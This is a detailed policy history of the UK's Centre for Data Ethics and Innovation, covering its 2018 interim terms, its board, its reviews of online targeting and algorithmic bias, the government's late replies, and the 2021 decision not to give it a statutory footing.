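# The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation: governance, independence and the statutory footing it never received

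## The founding design and the promise of a legal basis, 2017 to 2018

The UK government set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI, or the Centre) in 2018 to advise it on the governance of data and artificial intelligence. The Centre sat inside the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), with a board of outside members and a staff of civil servants. It studied issues such as bias in algorithms and the targeting of people online, and recommended how to address them. It could not make or enforce rules. Ministers initially promised it a statutory footing, which meant that an Act of Parliament would establish it and set out its functions, so that a minister could not abolish it or change those functions by decision alone. They dropped the plan in 2021 and closed the board two years later, so the Centre kept the legal form that DCMS had introduced as provisional.

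### Where the idea came from

There were calls for such a body before ministers committed to one. The Royal Statistical Society had campaigned for a Council for Data Ethics since 2016. DCMS's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018) lists other forerunners, including a proposal by the innovation foundation Nesta for a machine intelligence commission and a report on big data by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. In June 2017 the British Academy and the Royal Society, the national academies for the humanities and the sciences, asked for a body to steward data governance as a whole. In their joint reply to the 2018 consultation, they repeated that the body should be independent of government as well as of industry, civil society and academia, and durable enough to build lasting confidence.

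The 2017 Conservative manifesto took up the idea, promising an expert Data Use and Ethics Commission to "advise regulators and parliament" on data use and on how to prevent its abuse. *A first look at the Manifestos*, by the health-privacy campaigners medConfidential, said the pledge might "sound good in theory". *Data Manifest(o)ations*, by information lawyers at Panopticon, was also doubtful and questioned what the commission would add to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. That July, Baroness Harding asked in the House of Lords what had become of the plan, and the minister, Lord Ashton, replied that the government was committed to a sound ethical framework (Hansard, via Parallel Parliament, 2017).

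By the Autumn Budget in November, the commission had become a Centre. The chancellor, Philip Hammond, said it would "enable and ensure safe, ethical and ground-breaking innovation" in AI and data-driven technologies, as quoted by Out-Law. DCMS later wrote that the Centre "evolves from" the manifesto commitment. Its purpose had shifted from preventing abuse to enabling innovation, and its main audience from regulators and Parliament to the government. The change of audience matters more for independence, because a body that advises Parliament can criticise a minister to somebody else, whereas the Centre's chair would answer to the minister.

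### The forms an advisory body can take

How far a minister controls an advisory body depends partly on its form. The Cabinet Office reserves the term "arm's-length body" for organisations that carry out government functions with some separation from their sponsoring ministers. The guiding principle in its April 2016 guidance for departments, *Classification Of Public Bodies*, is "the degree of freedom that body needs from ministerial control". The term does not cover teams within a department or expert committees, which are groups of outside specialists who advise from inside the department. The table compares these two with the two kinds of arm's-length body closest to the Centre's case.

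| Form | Appointments | Money | Staff | Publication and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office or taskforce in a department | A minister or official picks the head, usually a civil servant | Department's budget | Civil servants | No accounts of its own |
| Expert committee | A minister or officials pick the members | Department's budget | Outside specialists, with civil servants in support | Terms of reference; no accounts of its own; no regular formal review |
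| Advisory arm's-length body | A minister picks the members under public appointments rules | Department's budget | Outside specialists, with civil servants in support | Terms of reference and a framework document; a review at least once a Parliament |
| Executive arm's-length body | A minister normally picks the chair and non-executive members | Usually a grant from the department | Its own public servants | Its own annual report and accounts |

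A statutory basis does not in itself determine how close a body is to government. An Act can create an arm's-length body or a committee within a department, and Parliament can decide how either is appointed, funded and staffed. About half of the 141 advisory arm's-length bodies in 2016 had some basis in statute, according to the Cabinet Office's *Functional Review of Bodies Providing Expert Advice to Government* (2017).

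An Act makes the plainest difference when a body is to be closed. A department can wind up a committee by its own decision if it created it that way. *How to abolish a public body* (Dalton, Amos and Gill, 2023) notes that even advisory bodies at arm's length are relatively easy to abolish or to convert into departmental committees, and that their number fell from 500 in 2010 to just over 100 in 2022. By contrast, a minister announced the abolition of the Audit Commission, a statutory corporation that oversaw the auditing of local government, in August 2010, but it took an Act of 2014 to abolish it, and the commission kept working until March 2015. For some years there was a shorter route, because the Public Bodies Act 2011 let a minister abolish a body by order if it was listed in the Act's first schedule (*Public Bodies Act 2011 Explanatory Notes*, 2011). Orders under that Act still took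 a little over three months on average to get through Parliament, according to the Hansard Society's *Bonfire of the quangos legislation fizzles out*. The listings lapsed after five years, so that route had closed before the Centre existed. A statutory footing therefore makes closure slower and more public, but does not rule it out.

In a 2017 review, the Cabinet Office concluded that no classification can guarantee independence, and that expert committees could act as freely as arm's-length advisory bodies if they had a clear remit and good working practices. The review's evidence came largely from departments and the chairs of existing bodies, who had reasons to think well of their own arrangements. Some chairs of bodies that had lost arm's-length status told academic researchers that they now found it harder to hold ministers' attention. But arm's-length status did not ensure openness.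 Just under half of the advisory bodies that had it published no easily accessible minutes, and only about a third had published an annual report for the latest year. A sample of expert committees did about as well.

The review made the expert committee the default for new advisory bodies. It kept arm's-length status mainly for bodies that scrutinise a department's own decisions and for those that are "effectively an organisation", with more than about five staff and £500,000 a year as rough signs. DCMS was already recruiting dedicated staff for the Centre, so the Centre was close to the second exception from the start.

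The Cabinet Office deliberately made arm's-length status hard to get. Its guidance, *The Approvals Process for the Creation of New Arm’s-Length Bodies*, describes such bodies as a last resort. A proposal had to meet at least one of three tests (a need for outside technical expertise, for absolute political impartiality, or for facts established independently of ministers). Cabinet Office ministers and the Chief Secretary to the Treasury then had to approve it before any announcement. The Centre could probably have met one of the tests, but it was harder to show that only a new body would do. Dunton's (2018) *Cabinet Office updates guidance on quango creation ahead of Brexit* reports that the Cabinet Office published the twelve-stage process in March 2018, so it was new when DCMS came to design the Centre.

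### What DCMS proposed in June 2018

WiredGov's *Consultation on Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation launched* (2018) records that DCMS opened its consultation on 13 June 2018, the day it named Roger Taylor as chair. Taylor had co-founded the health data company Dr Foster and chaired Ofqual, the exams regulator. The department said it would seek a statutory footing for the Centre "as soon as possible" to "enshrine and strengthen" its independent advisory status, and called this critical to the Centre's "long-term capacity, independence and authority".

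DCMS gave little argument for putting the Centre on a statutory footing, though there was a case for one. An Act could give the Centre powers, prevent a minister from closing it alone, and lend its advice the backing of Parliament. But the department also proposed that the early working arrangements should be the starting point for the statutory body. Under those arrangements the chair would set strategy "in dialogue with" the Secretary of State, take account of the government's priorities, and answer to the Secretary of State for the Centre's performance. Legislation based on them would have protected the Centre's existence but might have left its relationship with the minister much as it was.

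DCMS described an arm's-length body as one possible form for a statutory Centre, and said this form would need separate approval. It also said the Centre might need a power to request information from businesses, regulators, public bodies or departments, so that it could base its recommendations on evidence. If that power significantly expanded the Centre's remit, it would require further legislation and probably another consultation.

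The department chose to start the Centre without an Act because legislation would take time and the problems were pressing. A provisional phase would also let it see which functions were worth writing into law. This was a reasonable approach, but it left the Centre dependent on a later minister's willingness to legislate.

The Centre was to advise and leave regulation to existing bodies. DCMS argued that the UK already had a strong network of regulators for the sectors that use data and AI, so any new formal powers should probably go to them, while the Centre found the gaps and advised on how to fill them. The British Academy and Royal Society added that organisations might be less willing to engage with the Centre if it could regulate them, and called a statutory footing without regulatory power a good balance. They also recognised that people could ignore the Centre's advice, and suggested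 that Parliament might one day oblige regulators to consult it and take account of its recommendations.

### What respondents wanted

The consultation closed on 5 September with 104 responses, according to Wiggin's *Government publishes response to its consultation*. DCMS's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), the government response published that November, reports strong support for a statutory footing but gives no tally. A smaller number of respondents feared that a statutory footing would confuse the regulatory landscape. There was "considerable consensus" that legislation should wait until the Centre had completed a first phase of work and reviewed its functions. Many of the Centre's supporters had therefore asked for the delay, which was also convenient for ministers.

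There was much less agreement about the Centre's powers. *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, by the health policy think tank PHG Foundation, endorsed a statutory footing in one sentence but named no power that should go with it. In the ICO's *The Information Commissioner's response* (2018), written before the Centre opened, Elizabeth Denham accepted that a statutory footing might be necessary to support the Centre's independent advisory status, but wanted its form to be decided in light of experience. She was concerned that a power to request information, the only concrete power under discussion, could conflict with her own powers and affect her investigations.

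The British Academy and Royal Society wrote that the prospect of a statutory basis would shape how others reacted to the Centre from the start. If so, the promise itself gave the Centre authority for as long as people believed it.

Some businesses told DCMS that the plans for the Centre dwelt too much on ethics and too little on innovation. Charities, campaign groups and academics worried that a body with close links to industry might be unable to challenge unethical practice effectively. DCMS replied that ethics and innovation support each other, since clear ethical guidelines build the confidence that new products need, and it told the Centre to be mindful of conflicts of interest. Where the two aims conflict, the terms of reference, which set out the Centre's purpose and functions, said only that it should "appropriately balance" them. They also asked for independent and impartial advice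 that took into account the UK's attractiveness to investors in data-driven technology. A body can do both, but these terms gave the critics reason for concern.

### The interim terms

In November DCMS announced the board and confirmed how the Centre would run before any legislation:

- The Centre was an advisory committee of DCMS, and civil servants from the department staffed it.
- The chair was accountable to the Secretary of State for the Centre's performance.
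- The chair had to agree the annual work programme with the Secretary of State.
- The government would respond to substantive recommendations within six months.
- The Centre would send the Secretary of State an annual report on its recommendations, activities and progress, and the Secretary of State would lay it before Parliament.

DCMS promised to publish the Centre's reports and expected its board meetings to be open where practical. At the end of the interim phase, the Centre was to publish an assessment of how the country governed data and AI.

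The six-month deadline was an improvement, because in June DCMS had offered only a yearly response. But the Centre lost some control over its work programme. In June it was to choose its projects "in dialogue with government"; now the chair "must agree" them with the minister. The government had already commissioned the first two, on online targeting and on bias in algorithmic decisions, through the 2018 Budget. At this stage the Centre's independence lay in what its board could conclude and publish, and it had hardly any independence in its staff or its choice of subjects. The reply deadline and the annual report appear in the body of the government response but not in the annexed terms of reference, and both were departmental undertakings with no basis in law.

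Under the June draft terms, the Centre was expected to "report regularly to Parliament" on whether the regulation of AI and data use was adequate. The final terms omit this duty, although respondents had repeatedly called for the Centre to report to Parliament, and DCMS gave no reason. The annual report was only a partial substitute, because it went through the minister and covered the Centre's own work rather than the adequacy of regulation. The planned assessment of governance partly covered this subject, but DCMS did not require the Centre to address it to Parliament. The final terms also dropped the function of setting high-level ethical principles for the use of data and AI.

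The promise of a statutory footing remained, but with more conditions. "As soon as possible" became "at the earliest appropriate opportunity", subject to approvals and to space in the legislative timetable, and DCMS set no date for the end of the interim phase. DCMS still wrote as though an Act would come, instructing the Centre in its terms to work out which powers it might need "when" it gained a statutory footing. The interim Centre would be in London because it was part of DCMS, but the location of the statutory Centre would be decided under Cabinet Office guidance, which generally required new arm's-length bodies to be at least 60 miles from Whitehall.

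At least one contemporary report described the promised statutory footing as if it already existed. *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation launched after Government publishes response* (2018), a news item from the Society for Computers and Law (SCL) dated 21 November, called the new Centre purely advisory "although on a statutory footing". The Centre was purely advisory, but no Act mentioned it, and the government response that the item summarised refers throughout to an "interim" body in a "pre-statutory" phase.

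## How the Centre worked under its interim terms, 2018 to 2021

The interim terms governed the Centre throughout Roger Taylor's time as chair, from July 2018 to July 2021. In its July 2019 *Interim report* on online targeting, the Centre called itself an independent advisory body "set up and tasked by the UK Government". The board reached its own conclusions, one of which would have put a new duty on government departments. But ministers chose its members, funded its staff, and were late with both of the replies they had promised.

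### The first board

Jeremy Wright, then Digital Secretary, appointed eleven members to sit with Taylor, after DCMS ran an open competition in the summer of 2018. The UK Government's *Stellar new board appointed to lead world-first Centre for Data Ethics* gives their backgrounds. Edwina Dunn had founded the customer-data company Dunnhumby. Richard Sargeant worked for ASI Data Science and Kriti Sharma for Sage, both technology companies. Luciano Floridi, Adrian Weller and Susan Liautaud came from universities. Dame Patricia Hodgson had chaired Ofcom, the communications regulator, and Dame Glenys Stacey had run Ofqual, the exams regulator. The other three sat in the House of Lords: Baroness Rock, the fertility scientist Lord Winston, and Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford.

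Most of these people had reputations that did not depend on a minister's favour, which gave the board some independence in practice. But none held a listed post with a consumer or digital rights group, although campaigners had been among those most worried about the Centre's links to industry.

Members' terms ran for two years from 26 November 2018. According to the Centre's *Two year review* (2021), the first board's tenure was only coming to an end in July 2021, so at least some members must have stayed beyond their original terms. Under such short terms, members who want to continue depend on the minister who makes the appointments.

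The Centre first published details of the board's pay in October 2019, eleven months into those terms. The October 2021 version of its *Remuneration information of the CDEI advisory board* applied to the second board and set each member's pay at £10,800 a year for up to three days a month, or £300 a day for a member who worked the full allowance.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation did not publish its register of board members' interests, *CDEI Advisory Board* (2020), until 1 May 2020, about 17 months after the terms began and three months after it made its recommendations on online targeting. Members may well have declared their interests privately before then, and a late register is not evidence of a conflict. But outsiders had no register to consult while the board was deciding what to recommend about companies that profit from personal data.

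### Staff and money

The Centre's staff grew from 3 in 2018 to 46 in 2021, and its annual budget grew from £2.5 million in 2019/20 to £4.5 million in 2021/22. By then, its staff and budget were each about nine times the rough threshold above which the Cabinet Office would consider arm's-length status for an advisory body, but it remained an expert committee with a large secretariat.

DCMS funded the Centre from its own budget, so the department could expand or shrink the Centre like any other team. The Centre had no separate accounts in which the public could track a cut.

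DCMS also recruited the Centre's senior official. Civil Service World's *DCMS upgrades Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation role* quotes the candidate pack, in which Susannah Storey, a DCMS director-general, wrote that the successful applicant would "support DCMS in making the case for necessary future growth". She also called the Centre "a critical part of the UK's digital policy toolkit", which was friendly but is how a department talks about one of its own teams.

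Besides publishing twelve reports, the staff increasingly worked on other bodies' projects. They advised on the NHS contact-tracing app, helped Police Scotland design oversight for its use of data, and supported the Ministry of Defence in writing ethical principles for AI. Advice given during a project can change it more than a report published afterwards. This role also made the Centre a partner in work that it might otherwise have assessed from outside.

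### The two commissioned reviews

The Centre published its *CDEI Review of online targeting* on 4 February 2020. Online targeting is the use of data about people to decide which posts, videos and adverts each of them sees. For the review, the Centre examined the work of eight regulators and took evidence from platforms, advertisers and academics. It also commissioned the polling company Ipsos MORI to hold two days of discussion with 147 members of the public and to survey about 2,200 adults. When the review was published, the Centre noted that the government had promised to respond within six months.

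The bias review followed in November 2020 and examined algorithms that inform decisions about individuals in recruitment, financial services, policing and local government. Its most demanding proposal was a mandatory duty of transparency on every public body whose algorithms have a significant influence on significant decisions about people. The duty would have applied to central government, including the Centre's own department. The proposal is the best evidence that the board could press ministers for more than they had offered.

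Oliver Dowden, by then Secretary of State, answered both reviews together in the UK Government's *Letter from Secretary of State to Roger Taylor* (2021). The letter is dated 1 July 2021, and the government published it four days later, as Taylor was leaving. The detail is in two attachments, the UK Government's *Appendix A* (2021) on bias and *Appendix B* (2021) on targeting.

| Review | What the Centre recommended | Where the government stood in July 2021 |
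|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Regulate the systems that promote posts, videos and adverts | A draft Online Safety Bill covered user-generated content and search, with Ofcom as regulator, but excluded advertising |
| Targeting | Power to make platforms give independent researchers secure access to data | Ofcom would study the question and could issue guidance |
| Targeting | Public archives of high-risk adverts, such as those for politics, jobs and credit | Ministers welcomed the archives of political adverts that some companies had set up voluntarily |
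| Targeting | More control for users over how platforms personalise what they see | Voluntary design guidance, and a planned code of conduct for dominant firms |
| Bias | Mandatory transparency duty on public bodies | A pilot of transparency measures, with no decision on a duty |
| Bias | Possibly a greater role for the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) in investigating algorithmic discrimination | The EHRC was considering AI as a priority and drafting guidance |

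The government missed both deadlines. Its reply to the targeting review was due in early August 2020 and came almost 17 months after the review. Its reply to the bias review, due in May 2021, took about seven months. In February 2021, DCMS said only that it would respond to the bias review "in due course". Dowden did not mention the six-month undertaking and cited no earlier reply to either review. He listed policy documents that touched on the targeting recommendations, but the earliest, a consultation on labelling online campaign material, dated from August 2020, the month the targeting deadline expired.

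The pandemic explains some of the delay, and the Centre was not the only body kept waiting. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the Prime Minister on ethical standards, published a report on AI in February 2020, and the government replied 15 months later. When a House of Lords committee reported in December 2020, the government replied in a little over two months, so it could evidently respond quickly to Parliament. The Centre had only a departmental undertaking to rely on, and the department faced no consequences for breaking it.

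In its two-year review, the Centre claimed that the draft Online Safety Bill had taken up "the spirit" of its recommendations on targeting. The claim is fair for the central recommendation. The draft bill regulated companies' systems and processes rather than categories of content, as the Centre had advised, and gave Ofcom broad powers to demand information. But the government was already preparing online safety legislation when the Centre began its review of targeting, and Appendix B says only that the Centre's evidence informed policy that was developing in parallel. The Centre probably strengthened a plan that ministers already had. It asked for more on advertising, researchers' access and public archives, but got further study or voluntary action.

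Appendix A is less convincing as a record of influence, because several of the developments it lists had other origins. It cites a purchasing system that set ethical requirements for AI suppliers, which opened in September 2020, two months before the bias review. It also cites the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which Ofcom, the ICO and the Competition and Markets Authority coordinate their work. The forum fits the Centre's earlier advice on targeting, but it also predates the bias review. The EHRC was writing its guidance because the Committee on Standards in Public Life had requested it. A passage about a working group of 32 regulators and other organisations appears almost word for word in the government's replies to the Lords in February 2021, to the standards committee in May and to the Centre in July.

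The proposed transparency duty led to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for publishing details of algorithmic tools. The government neither accepted nor rejected the duty, but the Centre worked with the Cabinet Office on the pilot from which the standard developed.

### Annual reports and open meetings

The two-year review gives the number of reports, blog posts and events the Centre produced. Neither the review nor Dowden's letter mentions the promised annual report to Parliament or any board meeting open to the public. Either may still have happened, but a review of the Centre's achievements would have been the natural place to record them. The review did cover much of what an annual report should have contained, but it came three years after the Centre began.

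The Centre's *AI barometer* of June 2020 examined opportunities, risks and governance problems in five sectors. It was probably the nearest thing to the promised assessment of how the country governed data and AI.

Parliament could still question the Centre. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2019) records a session that February in which members asked Taylor, the only witness, 74 questions.

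### Taylor's other post

Taylor chaired Ofqual from December 2016 to December 2020, according to the UK Government's *Roger Taylor* biography, so he led both Ofqual and the Centre for more than two years. In August 2020, after the pandemic had stopped that summer's exams, Ofqual used a statistical model to adjust the A-level grades that teachers had proposed. Many students received lower grades than proposed, and the government abandoned the model within days. The Centre was then about to report on bias in algorithms.

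Official scrutineers had at least two chances to raise this. On 1 September an MP asked DCMS what role it had played in Taylor's appointment to the Centre. The MP did not mention Ofqual in the question, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, though the timing suggests a connection. John Whittingdale, a DCMS minister, replied only that the then Secretary of State had appointed Taylor in July 2018 "following an open and fair competition".

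Six weeks later Taylor gave evidence to the Lords Liaison Committee, which was following up an earlier Lords inquiry into AI. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2020) shows that another witness, Carly Kind of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on data and AI, mentioned the A-level results as an example of how people define fairness differently. Nobody asked Taylor about Ofqual, or about the Centre's independence or legal status. Wright had appointed two of the questioners, Baroness Rock and the Bishop of Oxford, to the Centre's board. The chair drew attention to members' declared interests at the start, and the bishop said he had worked closely with Taylor, but the connection still made the session a poor test of the Centre's independence.

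The overlap at Ofqual was a problem whether or not it affected the Centre's work, because the Centre could hardly have judged the grading model without also judging its own chair. A statutory footing would not necessarily have prevented the overlap, since ministers could have appointed the same person to chair a statutory body.

### What official scrutineers recommended

*Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards* (2020), by the Committee on Standards in Public Life, was the fullest outside assessment of the Centre's status in these years. The committee found that the Centre "does not yet have a clearly defined purpose" and lacked a statutory footing. Some witnesses wanted a new statutory body that could license technology, and Lord Sales, a Supreme Court judge, had called for an expert regulator of algorithms. The committee rejected a new regulator because it would overlap with those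 already covering each sector. It instead wanted a "regulatory assurance" body that would find gaps in regulation and advise regulators and government.

The committee thought the Centre had many of the skills for this role, but said that such a body would need "full independence from government" to advise without political interference. It also wanted the Centre to set mandatory assessments of the impact of public-sector AI, because departments should not write the tests for systems they wanted to use. That argument counted against leaving the Centre inside a department. The committee urged ministers to act swiftly, but it also asked them to clarify the Centre's purpose before they legislated, which gave them a reason to wait, as the advice of many respondents had in 2018.

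The Lords Liaison Committee published its report on 18 December 2020, according to the UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020). The committee wanted the Centre to publish national standards for the ethical development and use of AI, and to help train regulators. It also said that the Centre, "and the Government with them", should challenge unethical uses of AI by "other governments or organisations". This wording casts the Centre as the government's ally and does not mention challenging the UK government itself, which would test the Centre's independence most. None of the conclusions that DCMS reproduced in its reply called for a statutory footing.

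In that reply, the *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport did not say whether the Centre would set national standards. It pointed to existing guidance and said twice that the government was considering the Centre's future functions.

The standards committee got a little more from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government Response to the Committee on Standards in Public Life's 2020 Report* (2021), dated 19 May. DCMS now planned for the Centre to monitor AI, work with partner organisations and test practical interventions. The committee had wanted the Centre to find regulatory gaps, but DCMS pointed to the regulators' own forum for that task. It said that the government had consulted on whether changing the Centre's legal status would help it do its job, and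 that ministers would receive advice in April, which had already passed. DCMS neither repeated nor withdrew its promise of a statutory footing. It referred to the Centre's "existing independent status", although in 2018 it had said that legislation was needed to strengthen that status.

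## The decision against a statutory footing, 2020 to 2021

On 1 July 2020 an MP asked DCMS whether it was government policy to make the Centre an independent, statutory body. John Whittingdale, the minister for media and data, replied on 7 July that the government was considering the Centre's future functions, which would "inform decisions on its future status". In 2018 the department had told the Centre to prepare for "when" it gained a statutory footing, but Whittingdale now treated the footing as undecided and put the choice of functions first. Choosing functions that needed no legal separation would also have settled the question of status.

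### The question in the National Data Strategy

DCMS raised the question of a statutory footing in its *National Data Strategy* (2020), a plan for the use of data across government and the economy published on 9 September 2020. In the foreword, Oliver Dowden described data as a source of "opportunities to be embraced, rather than threats against which to be guarded". Two paragraphs on the Centre list its reviews and reports, then describe "partnership working", in which its staff helped an organisation overcome a specific obstacle to responsible innovation and offered the method to others. DCMS wanted more of this work, and would ask the Centre to "build on its existing independent status" and give practical support to the technical development of new interventions. The government would then "consider whether putting the CDEI on a statutory footing would enhance these functions".

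DCMS now assumed the Centre was independent and judged the case for an Act by whether it would help the Centre do its job. An Act is much harder to justify on that basis if the job is helping a council or a company try out a new method.

Just before this passage, DCMS gave an example of a data adviser with more authority. The National Data Guardian, a post the government created in 2014, represents the public's interests in the confidentiality of health and care records. Since 2019 the Guardian has been able to issue official guidance that hospitals, care homes and other public bodies must take note of. The British Academy and the Royal Society had raised a similar idea for the Centre in 2018, that regulators be obliged to take account of its advice, but DCMS did not suggest this.

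The public consultation on the strategy ran for 13 weeks, until 9 December. Question 11 in the UK government's *UK National Data Strategy consultation* (2020) asked people to rate, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed with three functions for the Centre: monitoring AI, working in partnership, and piloting and testing interventions. Question 11a then asked: "How would a change to statutory status support the CDEI to deliver its remit?"

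The second question had no scale, so it could not produce a simple count of people for and against. It did not describe the legal form or powers an Act might give the Centre. It asked only about delivering the remit, so anyone who wanted an Act to protect the Centre from ministers had to raise the point unprompted.

### medConfidential's reply

The campaign group medConfidential wanted a more independent Centre but opposed a statutory footing. In its line-by-line reply, medConfidential (2020) denied that the Centre was comparable to the National Data Guardian and saw "no evidence or apparent good reason" for an Act. It also asked to whom the Centre would owe its statutory "loyalties". The question was fair, because the Guardian speaks for the public on confidential records, whereas the Centre's terms told it to balance ethics against innovation and to advise the government. An Act based on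 those terms would have made the Centre harder to close without settling whose interests it should serve.

medConfidential proposed a different membership. It wanted the Centre to include lay people, on the model of a data governance panel that the Ministry of Justice was setting up. Departments would then receive advice with a grounding "beyond what a project team is willing to hear". In a shorter summary, medConfidential's *The National Data Strategy for Health and Care*, the group called for the Centre to be "fundamentally restructured" and pointed to a former health department board that had six lay members. It also wanted a change of personnel, because it objected to Roger Taylor's record on data.

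Lay members might well have asked questions that a board of technologists, academics and former regulators did not. But a minister would still have appointed them and could still have closed the body. medConfidential's own account of the Guardian illustrates the risk of closure. The government had abolished the nearest equivalent post in 2012, and created the Guardian two years later after scandals over patient data.

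### The response of May 2021

The government published its response on 18 May 2021, after receiving 282 replies from public bodies, businesses, charities, academics and individuals (UK Parliament, 2021). That total covers the whole strategy, so it does not show how many people answered the question about the Centre's status or what they wanted. The official summary in the UK government's *UK National Data Strategy (NDS) consultation* (2020) records only that feedback confirmed that the strategy's framework was "fit for purpose".

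In a passage of the response quoted by Computer Weekly, the government said that it was recruiting a new chair and a "refreshed board", and would announce them "in due course" with further detail on how the Centre would support the strategy. The passage contains no decision on a statutory footing. The Centre's staff evidently considered the question open, since on 24 May they wrote in CDEI's *Supporting new approaches to enable trustworthy data sharing and improve data access* (2021) that DCMS would release further detail on the Centre's functions and statutory status "in the coming period".

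DCMS was therefore recruiting people to lead the Centre before it had announced what kind of body the Centre would be.

### Whittingdale's statement of 10 September 2021

Whittingdale announced the decision in a written statement to the House of Commons, and a minister repeated it in the Lords the same day. MPs do not debate or vote on written statements, and he needed no vote because the promise of a statutory footing had never had legal force.

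He began with an internal review, which he called "robust". He said the review and the Centre's first two years of work had made clear that "more active support is needed" for responsible innovation with data, but he gave no other finding from the review and did not say who had carried it out. He also said he had listened to the public through the consultation, but did not say what respondents had told him about the Centre's status.

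Whittingdale therefore proposed a new role for the Centre. Its projects were to serve ministers' priorities at the time, and its main task would be "operationalising government's data and AI policy". This meant turning principles into things organisations could do, for instance by working out what a council should publish about an algorithm to be transparent. He said the Centre was already running pilots with partners in local government, transport, online safety, recruitment and social care.

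"Given these new objectives and ...", Whittingdale wrote, the Centre's status as an expert committee was "adequate", and the government was not planning to put it on a statutory footing "at this time". A later minister could therefore return to the idea, but Whittingdale set no date or condition for doing so.

He then ended the Centre's separate reporting to Parliament, including the annual report that DCMS had promised in 2018. Parliament would instead scrutinise the Centre like "any other aspect of departmental activity". MPs could still ask questions and committees call witnesses, but they would no longer have regular reports on the Centre to draw on.

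Whittingdale gave no reason for dropping the annual report beyond the word "similarly", which tied it to the decision on status. But a department can publish an annual report on a committee that has no basis in statute, so the decision on status did not require dropping the report.

In his statement to Parliament, Whittingdale described partnerships and the testing of new approaches at some length, but he did not mention the third function in the consultation, monitoring AI. Monitoring was the most likely of the three to produce unwelcome findings, because it involves examining what others do, including government departments. The Centre's staff could still do such work if ministers wanted it.

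He did not call the Centre independent either. In July 2020 he had written that the government had set it up to provide "independent, expert advice", and DCMS was still calling it independent in May 2021. In September the Centre was described only as "the UK government's expert body" on trustworthy data and AI.

The Centre and part of the industry welcomed the news. The post announcing it, CDEI's *Enabling trustworthy innovation to thrive in the UK* (2021), opens with the word "delighted", though civil servants were unlikely to criticise their ministers on an official blog. Sue Daley of the trade body techUK was pleased that the Centre's work programme matched the priorities of the National Data Strategy.

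An MP later asked DCMS how it had assessed the effectiveness of the Centre's governance. In its reply, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, DCMS described the Centre as "a team of civil servants supported by an expert advisory board" and said this arrangement was effective given the Centre's new role. As evidence, it cited projects including ethical principles for the Ministry of Defence's use of AI and work on the future regulation of self-driving vehicles. These show that the team was busy and that other departments wanted its help. DCMS did not say whether it had looked at how the government treated the Centre's advice, although by then the government had missed the deadline for responding to both of the Centre's commissioned reviews.

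### What "Data: a new direction" says about the Centre

On the same day, in a separate statement to Parliament, the government launched a ten-week consultation on data protection law called "Data: a new direction". Its passages about the Centre contain no plan to put it on a statutory footing, although the consultation is sometimes credited with one. Such a plan would have contradicted what Whittingdale told the Commons that day.

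Most of these passages cite the Centre's research. The consultation's section on AI, reposted as *AI and Machine Learning*, cited the bias review as evidence that organisations do not always understand their duties under equality law when they use algorithms, and that many see data protection law as a barrier to collecting the demographic data they need to detect bias. It also cited the AI barometer's finding that people in all the sectors examined saw biased decisions as the biggest risk, and the Centre's work on recruitment, where employers did not know how to offer a human review to thousands of rejected applicants. Elsewhere the government cited the Centre's July 2021 report on data intermediaries, organisations that manage access to data on behalf of others.

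In a less flattering reference to the Centre, the government complained of a "surfeit of guidance" on fairness in AI and named the Centre among the bodies producing it, alongside regulators and research institutes. It classed the Centre as a "non-regulatory" actor and did not propose to change that. The consultation also proposed compulsory reporting on algorithms by public bodies, similar to the duty in the bias review, but this concerned what those bodies would publish, not the Centre's legal form.

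The government did propose statutory changes to one oversight body, the ICO. DCMS's own summary, *Data: a new direction* (2021), mentions reform of the regulator but does not mention the Centre. In its June 2022 response to *Data: a new direction* (2022), the UK government praised the Centre's guide to privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations use data while revealing less of it. The government also announced that it would give the ICO a statutory board and require it to report every year on its strategy, performance and use of its powers. Ministers' summary of the response for Parliament, *Government response to 'Data: a new direction'* (2022), again discussed the ICO without mentioning the Centre.

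The mistaken attribution probably comes from confusing two consultations. The question about statutory status was in the 2020 consultation on the National Data Strategy, and the 2021 consultation appeared on the day ministers answered it.

The government was willing to legislate on the governance of one data body, the ICO, and thought that regular public reporting would make it more accountable. The case for formal reporting was stronger for the ICO because it had powers to enforce the law and the Centre had none. But ministers plainly saw such reporting as more than a formality, and they had just withdrawn it from the Centre.

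### The 2021 terms of reference

DCMS put the new arrangement into practice through terms of reference for 2021 to 2023, which the Secretary of State approved (CDEI, *Advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2021). The table compares these terms and Whittingdale's statement with the interim arrangements of 2018.

| | Interim arrangements, 2018 | Arrangements from 2021 |
|---|---|---|
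| Purpose | Advise the government on the governance of data and AI | Carry out projects with partner organisations; the board lends its expertise to them |
| Appointment | Secretary of State appoints the chair and members | Secretary of State appoints the chair and members |
| Control of budget | Money comes from DCMS's budget | Money comes from DCMS's budget; the board has no responsibility for spending |
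| Sign-off of publications | The board reaches its own conclusions; DCMS undertakes to publish the Centre's reports | The board has no responsibility for final sign-off |
| Staff | DCMS civil servants; the chair answers to the Secretary of State for the Centre's performance | Civil servants led by an executive director; the board has no responsibility for daily operations |
| Disputes | The chair deals with the Secretary of State, who must agree the work programme | The Centre's executives try to resolve them, then a DCMS director-general, then if necessary the Secretary of State |
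| Reports to Parliament | Annual report, which the Secretary of State lays before Parliament | None separate from DCMS |

The minister kept control over appointments and money, but the board's position changed. In 2018 DCMS had set up a committee with civil servants to support it. By 2021 the expert committee consisted only of the board, and its job was to support the civil servants. The new terms applied the word "independent" to the board's members and no longer to the Centre.

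The loss of sign-off matters most for independence. In 2020 the first board had recommended a transparency duty that would have bound its own department. Under the new terms, a board could offer the same advice, but officials would have the final say over what the Centre published about it. Any objection from members would go up through the department they were disagreeing with. Readers of a Centre report could therefore no longer assume that the board stood behind it, although the terms do not show that officials ever suppressed or softened anything.

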